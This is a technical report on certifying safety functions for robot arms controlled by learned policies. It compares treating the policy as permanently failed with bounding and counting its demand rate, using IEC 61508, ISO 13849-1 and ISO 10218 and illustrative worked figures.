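# Learned robot policies as sources of demand on certified safety functions

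## How a learned policy places demands on a safety function

A learned policy is a controller trained, rather than explicitly programmed, to map sensor input to robot motion. Engineers train such policies on recorded demonstrations, in simulation, or both, and use them for tasks that are hard to capture in hand-written rules, such as picking mixed parts out of a bin. Training does not produce a specification of how the policy can fail, so nobody can look up how often a given policy will swing the arm too fast, reach beyond its work area or keep moving towards a person who has stepped close. Industry usually leaves the policy uncertified and adds a separate safety function, which is a function of the control system, with a stated integrity level, that brings the robot to a safe state or keeps it there.

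That second system belongs to functional safety, a discipline decades older than learned robot control. Its parent standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), but machine builders mostly use two narrower standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1. All three rate a safety function by how seldom it fails. The simplest way to estimate danger to people from such a rating is to multiply how often dangerous situations arise by the probability that the function fails when one does. On a conventional machine, how often they arise depends on the layout and the habits of the people nearby, but on a robot with a learned policy it also depends on the policy. Engineers disagree about what anyone may still claim when that rate is unknown.

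### From the policy's output to the drives

One example is a robot arm at an unfenced sorting bench, in a hall where people walk past and occasionally reach into the same bins. Several times a second, the policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a short-term target, such as a new pose for the gripper. An ordinary motion controller converts the target into a smooth path for each joint and sends commands to the motor drives, typically hundreds of times a second. In machinery safety terms, the policy and the motion controller both belong to the non-safety-related part of the machine control system.

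The safety controller sits on a separate path, with its own processors and inputs. A laser scanner or light curtain detects people, and sensors in the joints measure the arm's position and speed. The controller compares measurements with limits and does not plan motion. When a measurement crosses a limit, the controller either cuts power to the drives or commands them to stop and checks that they do. Relays, contactors and brakes often carry out the stop. These parts wear with use, so manufacturers rate them by B10D, the number of operations after which 10% of components of a given type have failed dangerously.

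IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification with guidance on safety-related control systems, specifies that the safety system is separate and independent from the ordinary control system and takes no active part in the machine's process. IEC allows a few exceptions, such as two-hand controls. The evaluation of a safety function excludes the reliability of the ordinary control system and gives that system no credit for reducing risk. Whether a policy is careful or reckless therefore doesn't affect the safety function's rating.

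Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* lists twenty numbered functions for its robot arms, including limits on joint position, joint speed, tool position, force, momentum and power. When the force limit trips, the arm stops and then moves back to its position before the force rose. Only the stop is part of the safety function; the standard controller handles the movement back, which has no safety rating.

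The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, the drives lose power at once. In a category 1 stop, the arm decelerates under control and loses power once it is still. In a category 2 stop, the arm also decelerates under control, but the drives keep their power, so work can resume from the same point. On the Universal Robots arm, exceeding the factory-set torque limit triggers a category 0 stop, the emergency stop button triggers category 1, and a signal from an external protective device triggers category 2. The stop triggered by the external device is a protective stop, which a safety function commands to protect people. The company warns users not to rely on the emergency stop for this purpose, because somebody has to press it.

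### Activations and demands

The standards use "demand" in two senses. IEC defines a demand as any event that causes the safety system to perform its function. A note to the definition gives a narrower sense for deciding how often the function has to work. The demand rate can then be the rate of events "where harm would occur without intervention of the safety function", which may be lower than the rate at which the function triggers.

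In this report, an activation is any occasion when the safety function operates, whether or not it is needed. A demand is an occasion when harm would follow if the function did not act. Activations occur at a rate of *a* per hour and demands at a rate of *d* per hour.

Separation monitoring shows why the two rates can differ widely. This function measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person and stops the robot when the distance falls below a minimum. The minimum is the distance a person could walk before the arm stops, plus the distance the arm travels in that time, plus margins for measurement error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second (a speed that robot standards commonly assume), the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. An arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.5 seconds to stop, including the reaction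 time. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time and the arm 0.3, so the minimum is 1.1 metres before margins. At half the arm speed, the minimum is 0.58 metres before margins.

The calculation is for the worst case, in which a person walks straight at the arm while the arm moves straight at the person. Most people who come within 1.1 metres do something else, such as crossing the zone at an angle or stopping to read a label. These events activate the safety function, as does dust drifting in front of the scanner, but few of them would have injured anyone without it. Every activation cycles the hardware, which matters for wear and for finding faults, but only a demand can end in injury.

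The same sum shows that the policy contributes to the demand. A person standing 0.8 metres away triggers a stop if the policy is moving the arm at 1 metre per second, but not if it is moving the arm at half that speed. What causes the demand therefore depends on the type of safety function.

| Safety function | What triggers it | Who causes the demand | What changes the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain at the cell entrance | A person breaks the beams | The person | Foot traffic, layout, work habits |
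| Speed, force and workspace limits | The arm's motion reaches a set limit | The policy | Retraining, a new task, unfamiliar objects |
| Separation monitoring | Person and arm come too close for the current speed | Both | Any of these |

The distinctions between the rows are less clear in practice. A force limit can trip because somebody leans into a slow-moving arm, and a light curtain produces a demand only if the arm is moving dangerously when the person enters. The last column still matters, because a plant manager can reduce demands at a light curtain by moving a walkway, whereas the demand rate at a speed limit depends on the software. An overnight update can change that rate without visibly changing the cell.

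For an emergency stop IEC defines no demand mode at all, since its use depends on a human decision.

### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function can fail harmlessly, by stopping the robot without cause, or dangerously, by losing the ability to stop it. Built-in diagnostics catch many dangerous failures and stop the machine until somebody repairs it. The dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss matter most for the rating. These dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per hour, and the arm keeps working with no sign of a fault. To find them, technicians carry out a periodic test, called a proof test, at an interval T.

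Two measures follow from λ and T. PFD is the average probability that the safety function is unable to act when a demand arrives. Just after a proof test this probability is close to zero, and it climbs until the next test, so that over the years it traces a sawtooth. For a function with a single channel, meaning no redundant second path, the probability that a hidden failure has occurred by time *t* after the test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very nearly λt when λt is small. Averaged over the interval from 0 to T, that gives

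PFD ≈ λT/2.

On average, a hidden failure occurs halfway between proof tests, and the safety function is then unavailable until the next test. The formula assumes that the proof test finds every hidden failure, which IEC notes is usually not achievable for complex equipment.

PFH is the average frequency, per hour, at which the safety function fails dangerously. For a single channel, it is about λ and does not depend on T.

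The mode of operation determines whether a safety function is rated by PFD or PFH. PFD applies in low-demand mode, where the function receives at most one demand a year. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which is powered day and night but rarely called on. PFH applies in high-demand mode, where demands come more than once a year, and in continuous mode, where the function is always keeping the machine safe and its failure can lead directly to a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand's course slides, *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain the choice. If demands are rare, a failed function does no harm until one arrives, so the engineer needs to know how likely the function is to be in a failed state at that point. If demands are frequent or constant, a dangerous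 failure may lead straight to a hazardous event, so the engineer needs to know how often the function fails.

Some robot functions are hard to classify as either high-demand or continuous mode. The power limit on the Universal Robots arm limits the motor current dynamically while the arm keeps its speed, which looks more like continuous restraint than a response to an event. The target figures are the same for both modes. According to IEC, the distinction matters only for judging the diagnostics.

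Engineers grade the results on two scales, the safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508 and the performance level (PL) from ISO 13849-1. PL runs from *a*, the weakest, to *e*.

| SIL | PFD, low-demand mode | PFH per hour, high-demand and continuous mode | PL with a PFH in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | none; the machinery scale stops at SIL 3 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e |
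| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | c (below 3 × 10⁻⁶) and b (from 3 × 10⁻⁶) |
| none | – | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a |

ISO 13849-1 gives no PFD values for its PLs because it assumes high-demand or continuous operation throughout. IEC's 2023 specification for machinery makes the same assumption because, given the variety of machines, the demand rate on functions that protect people "is not known". It puts the range at anything from once an hour to once a year and has designers assume high demand. Machinery engineers had therefore long worked without a known demand rate before learned policies arrived, but that rate depended mostly on people's behavior, which does not change as abruptly as a retrained policy's can.

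The limit of one demand a year for low-demand mode is a convention. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students the reason for it as an open question. Under the first edition of IEC 61508 (1998), a function also left low-demand mode if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee call that second criterion outdated in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (2025), and the current edition of the standard (2010) has only the yearly limit.

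A third edition is close to publication, and no announced change moves the boundary between low and high demand. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the definitions that went out for a vote in February 2025, splits the old entry on modes of operation into separate entries for low, high and continuous demand. The floors for a single system stay at a PFD of 10⁻⁵ and a PFH of 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1, the general requirements, keeps one target table for low demand and another for high and continuous demand together. Voting on the final text of the definitions closed on 13 November 2026. The list of significant changes in IEC's 2026 final draft includes new software classes for artificial intelligence and new terms for diagnostics and common causes of failure, but nothing on demand modes. The list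 doesn't replace the definitions, so anyone who relies on the yearly limit should check them on publication. The exact limit matters little for a policy-driven arm, because even one demand a week is far above it.

### The basic model and the independence it assumes

Let *h* be the hazard frequency, the rate at which dangerous situations get past the protection. Over a long stretch of *t* hours, *d* × *t* demands arrive. Each meets a disabled safety function with probability PFD, so about *d* × *t* × PFD of them get through. Dividing by *t* leaves

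h = d × PFD.

Lundteigen and Rausand give this formula for low-demand functions. Designers usually solve it for PFD, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* does, which gives PFD = h/d. They choose a tolerable hazard frequency h, estimate the demand rate d, and divide to find the highest PFD the function can have.

Lundteigen and colleagues work through an example from the process industry, in which a safety function must open a valve if the pressure gets too high in a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. At two demands a year, the function needs a PFD of 5 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2), but at 20 a year, the same drum and valve require 5 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3). Both targets allow one failure to open per hundred years, with a mechanical relief device as backup for that failure. If a learned policy were the source of the demands instead, an engineer who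 could not estimate the demand rate *d* could not calculate the required PFD.

The formula assumes that demands arrive independently of the state of the safety function. Strictly, its second factor is the probability that the function has failed *given that a demand has just arrived*, and PFD, which is an average over all hours, can replace it only if that assumption holds. The assumption is reasonable for a visitor who strays into a cell, because the visitor has no connection with the electronics. A policy, however, shares a machine with the safety function, and possibly more. If the same voltage dip corrupts the policy's camera image and disables the scanner, demands cluster in the hours when protection is missing, and the true hazard frequency is higher than the product. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 5, on ways of determining a SIL, covers the general problem in a clause on common-cause failures,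 with a diagram of the case where they affect the control system and the safety system together.

The model also holds only when demands are rare compared with proof tests, and it overstates the hazard when they are frequent. Coverage, *c*, is the share of dangerous situations that the safety function is designed to detect and able to prevent. The product leaves out the remaining share, 1 − *c*, which bypasses the function however dependable it is.

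### A running example

This report uses one example robot arm to compare the competing views numerically. A learned policy controls the arm, which works beside people around the clock, 8,760 hours a year. A single-channel separation-monitoring function protects those people. All values are illustrative and do not describe a real product.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous undetected failure rate | λ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
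| Proof-test interval | T | 8,760 hours (one year) |
| Activations | a | 4 per hour, or 35,040 a year |
| Share of activations that are true demands | – | 1 in 50 |
| Demands | d | 0.08 per hour, or about 700 a year |
| Average probability of failure on demand | PFD ≈ λT/2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Average frequency of dangerous failure | PFH ≈ λ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |

The example's failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is of a realistic order of magnitude. Universal Robots states a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each of its safety functions, at PL d, and instructs integrators to add the PFH of any external device. Adding a scanner with a PFH of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ to an arm at that upper limit gives a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The commercial arm achieves its rate with a fault-tolerant architecture, whereas the example uses a single channel to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. At 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, one hidden dangerous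 failure would be expected in about 380 years of operation, or one a year across a fleet of 380 arms.

Both PFD and PFH put the function in the SIL 2 band. Demands arrive every twelve and a half hours on average, which is within the range the IEC considers normal for machinery, but activations occur every fifteen minutes, which is well outside it. The least certain number in the table is the 1 in 50 for *d*. The safety controller can count its own stops, but somebody has to judge whether each one prevented an injury.

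## The view that the policy can be treated as permanently failed

Machinery safety engineers usually do not use the demand rate *d*. They assume that the policy may command the worst possible motion at any moment, give it no credit for avoiding danger, and base the safety argument entirely on the PFH of the safety function, so it does not matter that nobody can specify how the policy fails.

### What the machinery standards assume

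The practice follows from IEC's rule that ordinary controllers get no credit for reducing risk. IEC gives two reasons to assume high demand. The first is that the demand rate is unknown. The second applies to functions that protect the machine itself and protect people only indirectly, which can include limits on position and speed. These functions are the only measure that reduces the risk.

Designers of process plants, by contrast, count the ordinary control system and the operators as layers of protection. According to IEC, the approaches differ because safety functions in a process plant mainly protect the process, operators know the design in detail, demands may be years apart, and there is much more time to react. On a machine, the safety function has to protect a person quickly, and that person may know nothing about how it works.

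IEC also expects the ordinary control system to fail, since it describes a class of safety functions for risks that originate in such failures. On this view, a learned policy is like any other controller without a safety rating. A hand-written robot program usually has no rating either, and a bug in one can swing the arm towards a person just as a badly trained policy can.

ISO's technical report on machine learning in machinery (2021) is compatible with that view. It covers machine learning designed to act within specific limits. It excludes machine learning designed to go beyond those limits with unpredictable effects, and AI inside the safety system. A policy with no guaranteed limits of its own can meet the report's condition only if something else imposes them, most obviously a rated safety function.

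### The argument as a fault tree

A fault tree breaks an accident down into the events that have to combine to cause it. For the example arm, the tree has two branches, and both must occur:

- Accident: the arm injures a person.
  - The policy commands a dangerous motion near that person. Probability: 1.
  - The safety function has failed dangerously and does not stop the motion. Frequency of such failures: PFH.

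Call the policy's event A and the safety function's event B. The probability of an accident is P(A) × P(B given A). Setting P(A) to 1 leaves only the safety function. The true P(A) is lower, but that can only help, because

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

As a rate, this becomes h ≤ PFH if somebody repairs the function after each accident, because the next accident then needs a new dangerous failure. For the example arm, the hazard frequency h is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

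The inequality holds for any two events, however closely they are linked, whereas the product d × PFD requires independence. The bound therefore still holds if a voltage dip disrupts the policy and the scanner together, as long as the PFH includes scanner failures from voltage dips.

The IEC rules do not depend on the fault tree, and "permanently failed" is an inference from "no credit". The inference is small because leaving a component out of the evaluation gives the same result as including it with a failure probability of 1.

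### What "failed" has to mean

IEC defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function. A policy that has crashed and outputs nothing meets that definition. On the example arm, the motion controller would then receive no new targets, the arm would come to rest, and nobody would be hurt. A fault tree that included a policy failed in this way would give a hazard frequency of zero, and an engineer could not use that figure to assess a working policy.

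An untrained policy is more dangerous because it moves the arm randomly, but random motion is seldom the worst possible. The argument depends on assuming a policy that could choose, at each moment, the command that would do the most harm given where people are standing.

Treating the policy as permanently failed means assuming that it may issue any command at any time, including a sudden lunge after a long stretch of good behavior. It does not mean assuming that the policy always commands the worst motion, since that would trip the safety function within seconds and the arm would spend the shift in a protective stop. The exact claim is that h ≤ PFH for every possible sequence of commands.

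### What the assumption buys

Suppose an update to the example policy raises the demand rate from 0.08 to 8 per hour. An engineer whose safety argument used the demand rate would have to estimate it again, probably after weeks of observation. Under the permanently failed assumption, the bound stays at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour because it never depended on the demand rate.

The same applies to new tasks if the hardware doesn't change. A policy retrained from sorting bolts to sorting bottles may move the arm quite differently, but every motion it can command was already in the set of possible commands. A new gripper or a heavier load is different because it changes how the arm stops and how contact affects a person.

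The argument also applies to hostile instructions. Some learned policies accept instructions in plain language, so a person could tell one to swing at a colleague. The safety controller never receives the instruction, which can at most make the policy issue the worst-case command that the engineer has already assumed.

The argument does not cover an attacker who can change the safety limits themselves. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, addresses this threat, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), which compares it with the 2011 edition. Manufacturers must now assess cyber threats and, where a threat could create a safety risk, add measures such as user authentication and encryption. The standard also sets rules for configuring safety parameters, including checks such as checksums,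 short codes computed from the settings. An unchanged checksum after a policy update is good evidence that the update did not change the safety limits.

### What ISO 10218 requires of the safety functions

Once the policy is left out of the calculation, the required PFH determines how much danger remains. ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete application, including the gripper and the cell. The 2011 edition required all robots to meet PL d with a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes.

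Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, set out the criteria. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, a top speed of at most 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of at most 50 newtons. Every other robot is Class II. Safety functions on a Class I robot need at least PL b or SIL 1. On a Class II robot, the manufacturer can choose among three options:

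- PL d with a category 3 architecture;
- SIL 2 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, meaning that one fault does not disable the function;
- PL d or SIL 2 with a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with no requirement for a second channel.

The last option is new, and its limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 258 years of continuous operation. The example arm's single-channel function, at 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, would meet that limit. The option moves robot standards closer to an argument based on the PFH alone. The product manager for safety at KEBA, an automation company, asked whether single-channel solutions would now appear in robotics in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft.

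The definition of Class I applies the worst-case assumption to the hardware, since manufacturers must classify a robot by the most its arm can do without any limit from its safety functions. Even a hostile policy cannot make a Class I arm push harder than 50 newtons. Ferraro and colleagues report that this force is below the onset of pain for every body area in a University of Mainz study. The arm's physical limits therefore provide some of the protection that a larger robot needs a safety function to provide.

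However, that protection applies only to the bare arm, because the classification excludes the gripper or tool. If an integrator fits a blade, the 50-newton limit gives much less protection, and a safety function at PL b only weakly supports a worst-case argument. PL b allows a PFH between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 11 to 38 years of continuous operation. Ferraro and colleagues also show that the integrator can't fix this just by adding better parts. If the robot's own stop reaches PL b and the tool's stop reaches PL c, and both belong to a single stop function with unknown individual PFH values, the whole function reaches PL b at most. The integrator then needs a better robot stop or a separate external function.

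The 2025 edition also says which functions a robot application must have. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives these examples from Part 2:

| Safety function | Status | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | All hazardous machine functions cease | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | The hazardous functions assigned to the protective devices cease | PL d or SIL 2 |
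| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Speed stays within a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Required under certain conditions | Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |

The enabling function is the hand-held switch that an operator must hold in its middle position while working near a live robot. Designers may depart from a default level if they carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex with these levels as informative (guidance), whereas the controls manufacturer IDEC lists an annex of performance requirements for safety functions as normative (binding). Integrators should check the standard itself to see whether the levels are binding before relying on a lower one.

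Each default level is set for a safety function, regardless of what controls the robot. A protective stop needs PL d whether a hand-written program or a neural network moves the arm, as one would expect if the policy is treated as permanently failed.

An unfenced bench needs more than the mandatory functions, because a protective stop needs a device that detects people. The integrator has to add separation monitoring, or limit power and force so that contact does not injure anyone. The 2025 edition treats both as capabilities for collaborative applications, in which a robot and a person work in the same protected space. The edition also adds safety functions that limit the robot's stopping time and distance, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

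BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, applies only to workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Someone who uses the standard and assumes the worst about the robot is therefore still making a fairly mild assumption about the people near it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of the standard on 7 September 2026, so European regulators presume that a robot built to them meets the Machinery Directive requirements those parts cover. The decision repeals the list from 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive. Manufacturers will need to check whether both parts are also listed under the new regulation.

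### A safety envelope around a trained planner

*Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes an attempt to build protection around a learned motion planner. The institute developed this protection for Hitachi and tested it on a simulated robot arm, which had to move a workpiece to a goal without hitting a worker who entered the workspace in various ways. The planner was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that provides no guarantees about the resulting motion.

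The team started from a list of generic AI risk factors, analyzed how each one affected this system, and chose measures to reduce the risks while the robot was running. The measures protect, monitor or check the planner, and together form what the institute calls an AI Safety Envelope. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, the team recorded how often the robot finished safely and how often it completed the task. Every measure raised the share of safe scenarios, and the full envelope did better than any single measure. With the full envelope, the robot also completed fewer tasks, because the envelope sometimes activated without a demand, intervening when the planner would have finished safely on its own.

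The experiment supports the idea of external protection, but it measures the share of scenarios that end safely, not the PFH used in the fault tree. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. If each scenario stood for one demand, the example arm, with 0.08 demands per hour, could then have up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, which is 80 times the arm's PFH.

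The measured share also depends on both the envelope and the planner. Another planner might get into situations that the envelope handles less well, so updating the planner would call for new tests. A test of the assumption that the policy has permanently failed would pair the envelope with a planner trained to cause collisions. Fraunhofer IKS instead aimed to turn an unreliable AI function into a dependable subsystem. That approach gives the protected planner some credit, whereas the machinery convention gives it none.

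*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) comes closer to a design that does not depend on the policy. At each planning step, the learned agent proposes a motion plan. A safety layer uses recorded data to compute the set of positions the robot could reach while following the plan, and checks whether that set touches an obstacle. If it does, the layer tries to adjust the plan. If it cannot find a safe one, the robot carries out a failsafe manoeuvre. The layer can work even with an untrained policy because it checks every plan in the same way. To take the place of the safety function in the fault tree, such a layer would still need a PFH, and hardware and software built to a stated integrity level.

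### What the bound still needs

Setting the policy's probability of failure to 1 makes the other premises harder to satisfy. On a conventional machine, a small gap in the protection may go unnoticed for years because the machine never makes the motion that would expose it. A policy that may command any motion could expose the gap at any time. An engineer who replies that the policy would hardly ever command that motion is no longer treating it as permanently failed.

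The minimum separation of 1.1 metres for an arm moving at 1 metre per second was based on the policy keeping the arm at that speed during the 0.1 seconds that the system took to react. A worst-case policy would accelerate the arm during that time. At an illustrative 5 metres per second squared, the arm would be moving at 1.5 metres per second when braking began and would need 0.7 seconds in all to stop. The person would walk 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds and the arm would travel 0.58, so the minimum separation rises to 1.7 metres before margins.

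A stretched-out arm carrying a heavy part also usually takes longer to stop than a folded, empty one. Hartmann and colleagues report that manufacturers must measure stopping performance at 33, 66 and 100% of maximum speed, load and extension, but only for robots without the new functions that limit stopping time or distance. For a learned policy, these functions are a better basis than the measurements, which help only if the engineer plans for the worst one. A limiting function is meant to keep the arm within a set stopping distance whatever the policy commands.

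The safety functions must also cover every hazard the policy can create. A separation monitor, even one with a perfect PFH, does not protect people from a part that the gripper throws. Stopping must be harmless too, which is doubtful if the arm has pinned someone's hand to the bench or if the robot stands on two legs and could fall.

The bound depends on separation, meaning that nothing the policy does can raise the PFH. The failures of the policy and the safety function need not be statistically independent. Separate processors and sensors rule out the obvious ways the policy could raise the PFH, but others remain. For example, frequent stops can wear out the contactors, and an update package might overwrite a safety parameter along with the policy.

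The PFH is calculated from hardware failure rates, so it doesn't account for mistakes in the safety controller's specification or software. These count as systematic failures, and IEC notes that resistance to such failures usually can't be quantified precisely. A conventional robot repeats a few paths, so a mistake that those paths never trigger may stay harmless for the life of the machine. A learned policy produces far more varied motion and is more likely to reach a combination of pose and speed that the safety software handles wrongly.

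People can also break the separation by bypassing the safety function. The bound does not account for how often the arm stops, and the example arm already stops every fifteen minutes. If an update made it stop every minute, the calculated hazard frequency would not change, but the staff would have a strong reason to move the scanner or bridge a contact. A safety function bypassed in this way no longer has the PFH on its certificate. IEC tells inspectors verifying a machine to look for manipulation of safeguards and for the motivation to defeat them, which frequent stops supply.

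## The view that the policy's demand rate must be limited and counted

Process engineers start by estimating how often dangerous situations arise. They treat the ordinary control system as one cause of those situations, assign it a failure rate, and add enough protection to reduce the remaining risk to a tolerable level. On a robot, this approach makes the policy's demand rate part of the safety argument. The designer sets an upper limit on the rate, and the operator counts demands to check that the policy stays below it.

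### The case for counting

Suppose two robot arms have identical safety functions, but one arm's policy makes a dangerous motion about once in ten years and the other's does so twice an hour. The bound h ≤ PFH is the same for both. If the safety function fails unnoticed, the first arm will probably reach its next proof test before it hurts anyone, while the second could injure someone within hours. A calculation that leaves out the demand rate therefore gives an engineer no reason to prefer the first policy.

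Fowler (2022) argues more generally, in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, that an analysis of how a safety function fails cannot show by itself whether the remaining risk is tolerable, because the remaining risk also depends on the risk without the function. Fowler therefore starts from the unprotected risk, which a fault tree gives when the safety function's probability of failure is set to 1. Machinery engineers instead set the policy's probability of failure to 1.

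The general standards also call for designers to record the demand rate. IEC (1997), in the final draft of the first edition of IEC 61508-1, requires the hazard analysis to document estimated demand rates. The people responsible for any non-safety system that could place demands on the safety function must also agree to the safety function's maintenance plan. For a learned policy, that would include the team that retrains it. In IEC 61511-1, the standard for the process industry, IEC (2003) requires the safety specification to list the assumed sources and rate of demand, and the highest acceptable rate of spurious trips.

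### From a tolerable frequency to a required PFD

A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a dangerous situation from becoming an injury. In a process plant, the layers include the ordinary control system, alarms that operators respond to, relief valves and the safety function. The engineer estimates how often the initial cause occurs and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each of the other layers fails. If the result is higher than the tolerable frequency, the safety function must reduce it to that level.

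Suppose a robot arm stacks boxes beside a walkway, behind a light mesh screen. The arm could hit someone walking by if the policy swings it past the edge of its work area. A safety-rated workspace limit is supposed to stop the arm at that edge.

| Step | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the tolerable frequency of this injury | – | 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| Estimate how often the policy swings the arm past the edge | – | 2 per year |
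| Multiply by the share of time that someone is within reach | 0.05 | 0.1 per year |
| Multiply by the probability that the screen fails to hold the arm back | 0.1 | 0.01 per year |
| Divide the tolerable frequency by what is left | 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.01 | PFD of at most 2 × 10⁻³ |

The workspace limit therefore needs to reach SIL 2. True demands occur about once in a hundred years, which is well within low-demand mode, so probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the right measure.

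The same calculation can set a maximum demand rate for the policy. If the workspace limit has a PFD of 1.3 × 10⁻³, like the safety function in the running example, the policy can swing past the edge of the workspace at most about three times a year. The workspace limit trips each time, whether or not anyone is there, so the operator can count the trips. If an update raised the count to 20 a year, the required PFD would drop to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the SIL 3 band, and the installed function would no longer be good enough.

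An engineer who treated the policy as permanently failed could not meet this target with the same hardware. A policy that may repeat the swing at any time could eventually get past the screen while someone is there, so the engineer could not take credit for the screen or the empty walkway. The PFH would have to be at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is SIL 4 and outside the range used for machinery. With the example's PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the bound is about 130 times the target. For a target this strict, the design is feasible only if the analysis gives the policy credit for rarely making the dangerous motion.

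That credit depends on the other numbers in the table, and the 0.05 is the least certain. It holds only if the policy is no more likely to err when someone is on the walkway. But a passer-by changes the camera image, perhaps into one unlike anything in the training data. If every bad swing happened while someone was within reach, the required PFD would be 10⁻⁴, twenty times stricter.

The layers must also be independent of the initial cause. IEC therefore forbids designers from using the same device for control and safety if its failure would cause a demand, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. A depth camera that feeds both the policy and the separation monitor would need such an analysis, because a frozen image could send the arm towards a person and also prevent the monitor from detecting them.

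The method is hard to apply to the unfenced bench in the running example. Dividing the same target by about 700 demands a year would give a PFD of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, far below the floor of 10⁻⁵ for a single system. IEC 61511-1 also prohibits designers from using the demand rate when they choose a SIL from the table of failure frequencies. Under the process standard, the designer would therefore still have to use a PFH rating for the bench, unless they first made demands much rarer, for example with a fence.

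### The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour

Both standards restrict how good a designer may assume an uncertified control system to be. Clause 7.5.2.4 in IEC's 1997 text sets four conditions for a control system that places demands on a safety function but is not itself designated as safety-related:

- Data must support the claimed rate of dangerous failures. The data can come from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognized procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment.
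- The claimed rate must be "not lower than" 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- The designer must identify all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account.
- The control system must be separate and independent from the safety-related systems and other protection.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To* reproduces IEC's 2005 summary, which gives the same conditions. Under a similar rule in clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511-1 (2003), the dangerous failure rate of a control system not built to that standard "shall not be assumed to be better than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. Both standards have newer editions, from 2010 and 2016, so designers should check the clause numbers and wording before citing them.

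The limit, about one dangerous failure in 11 years, is the upper end of the SIL 1 band. The IEC explains that a system outside the safety category should not get credit for a failure rate that would qualify as SIL 1.

The designer needs data to support a figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour for any ordinary controller, although the rule can look like permission to assume it. The policy beside the walkway makes two bad swings a year, which is 23 times the limit. At the bench, demands arrive at 8,000 times the limit. Even if the policy caused only a tenth of them, its rate would be 800 times the limit.

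For most learned policies, then, the condition on data is harder to meet. An industry database is little help because a recently retrained policy is not generic equipment. A reliability analysis can predict processor failures, but not bad motions chosen by a policy on a working processor. The remaining source is operating experience, and a claim near the limit requires hundreds of thousands of hours of it. The designer must also argue that the policy is still in "a similar application" after retraining or a change of task.

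The process standard also allows an ordinary control system to count as a protection layer if it reduces the risk by a factor of less than 10, which machinery practice does not allow. If the policy usually slows the arm when a person steps towards the bench, a process engineer could give it some credit for that, but would hesitate if the policy had caused the danger. IEC tells designers to consider that part of the control system may be the source of the event.

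### What happens if the designer claims more

If a designer claims a demand rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the policy, the policy becomes safety-related under the IEC standard and must meet the SIL that matches the claim. A rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour would require the policy to meet SIL 1, including its requirements for software development. The separate safety function was meant to avoid the need to certify the policy.

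The same consequence follows if the control system fails any of the four conditions, including the one on data. A policy with an unknown failure rate can still avoid certification, because the designer can claim a rate so high that it needs no supporting data. Machinery engineers effectively do this when they treat the policy as permanently failed. On this reading, IEC 61508 allows both approaches. A designer who wants credit for a better policy has to provide evidence, and cannot claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

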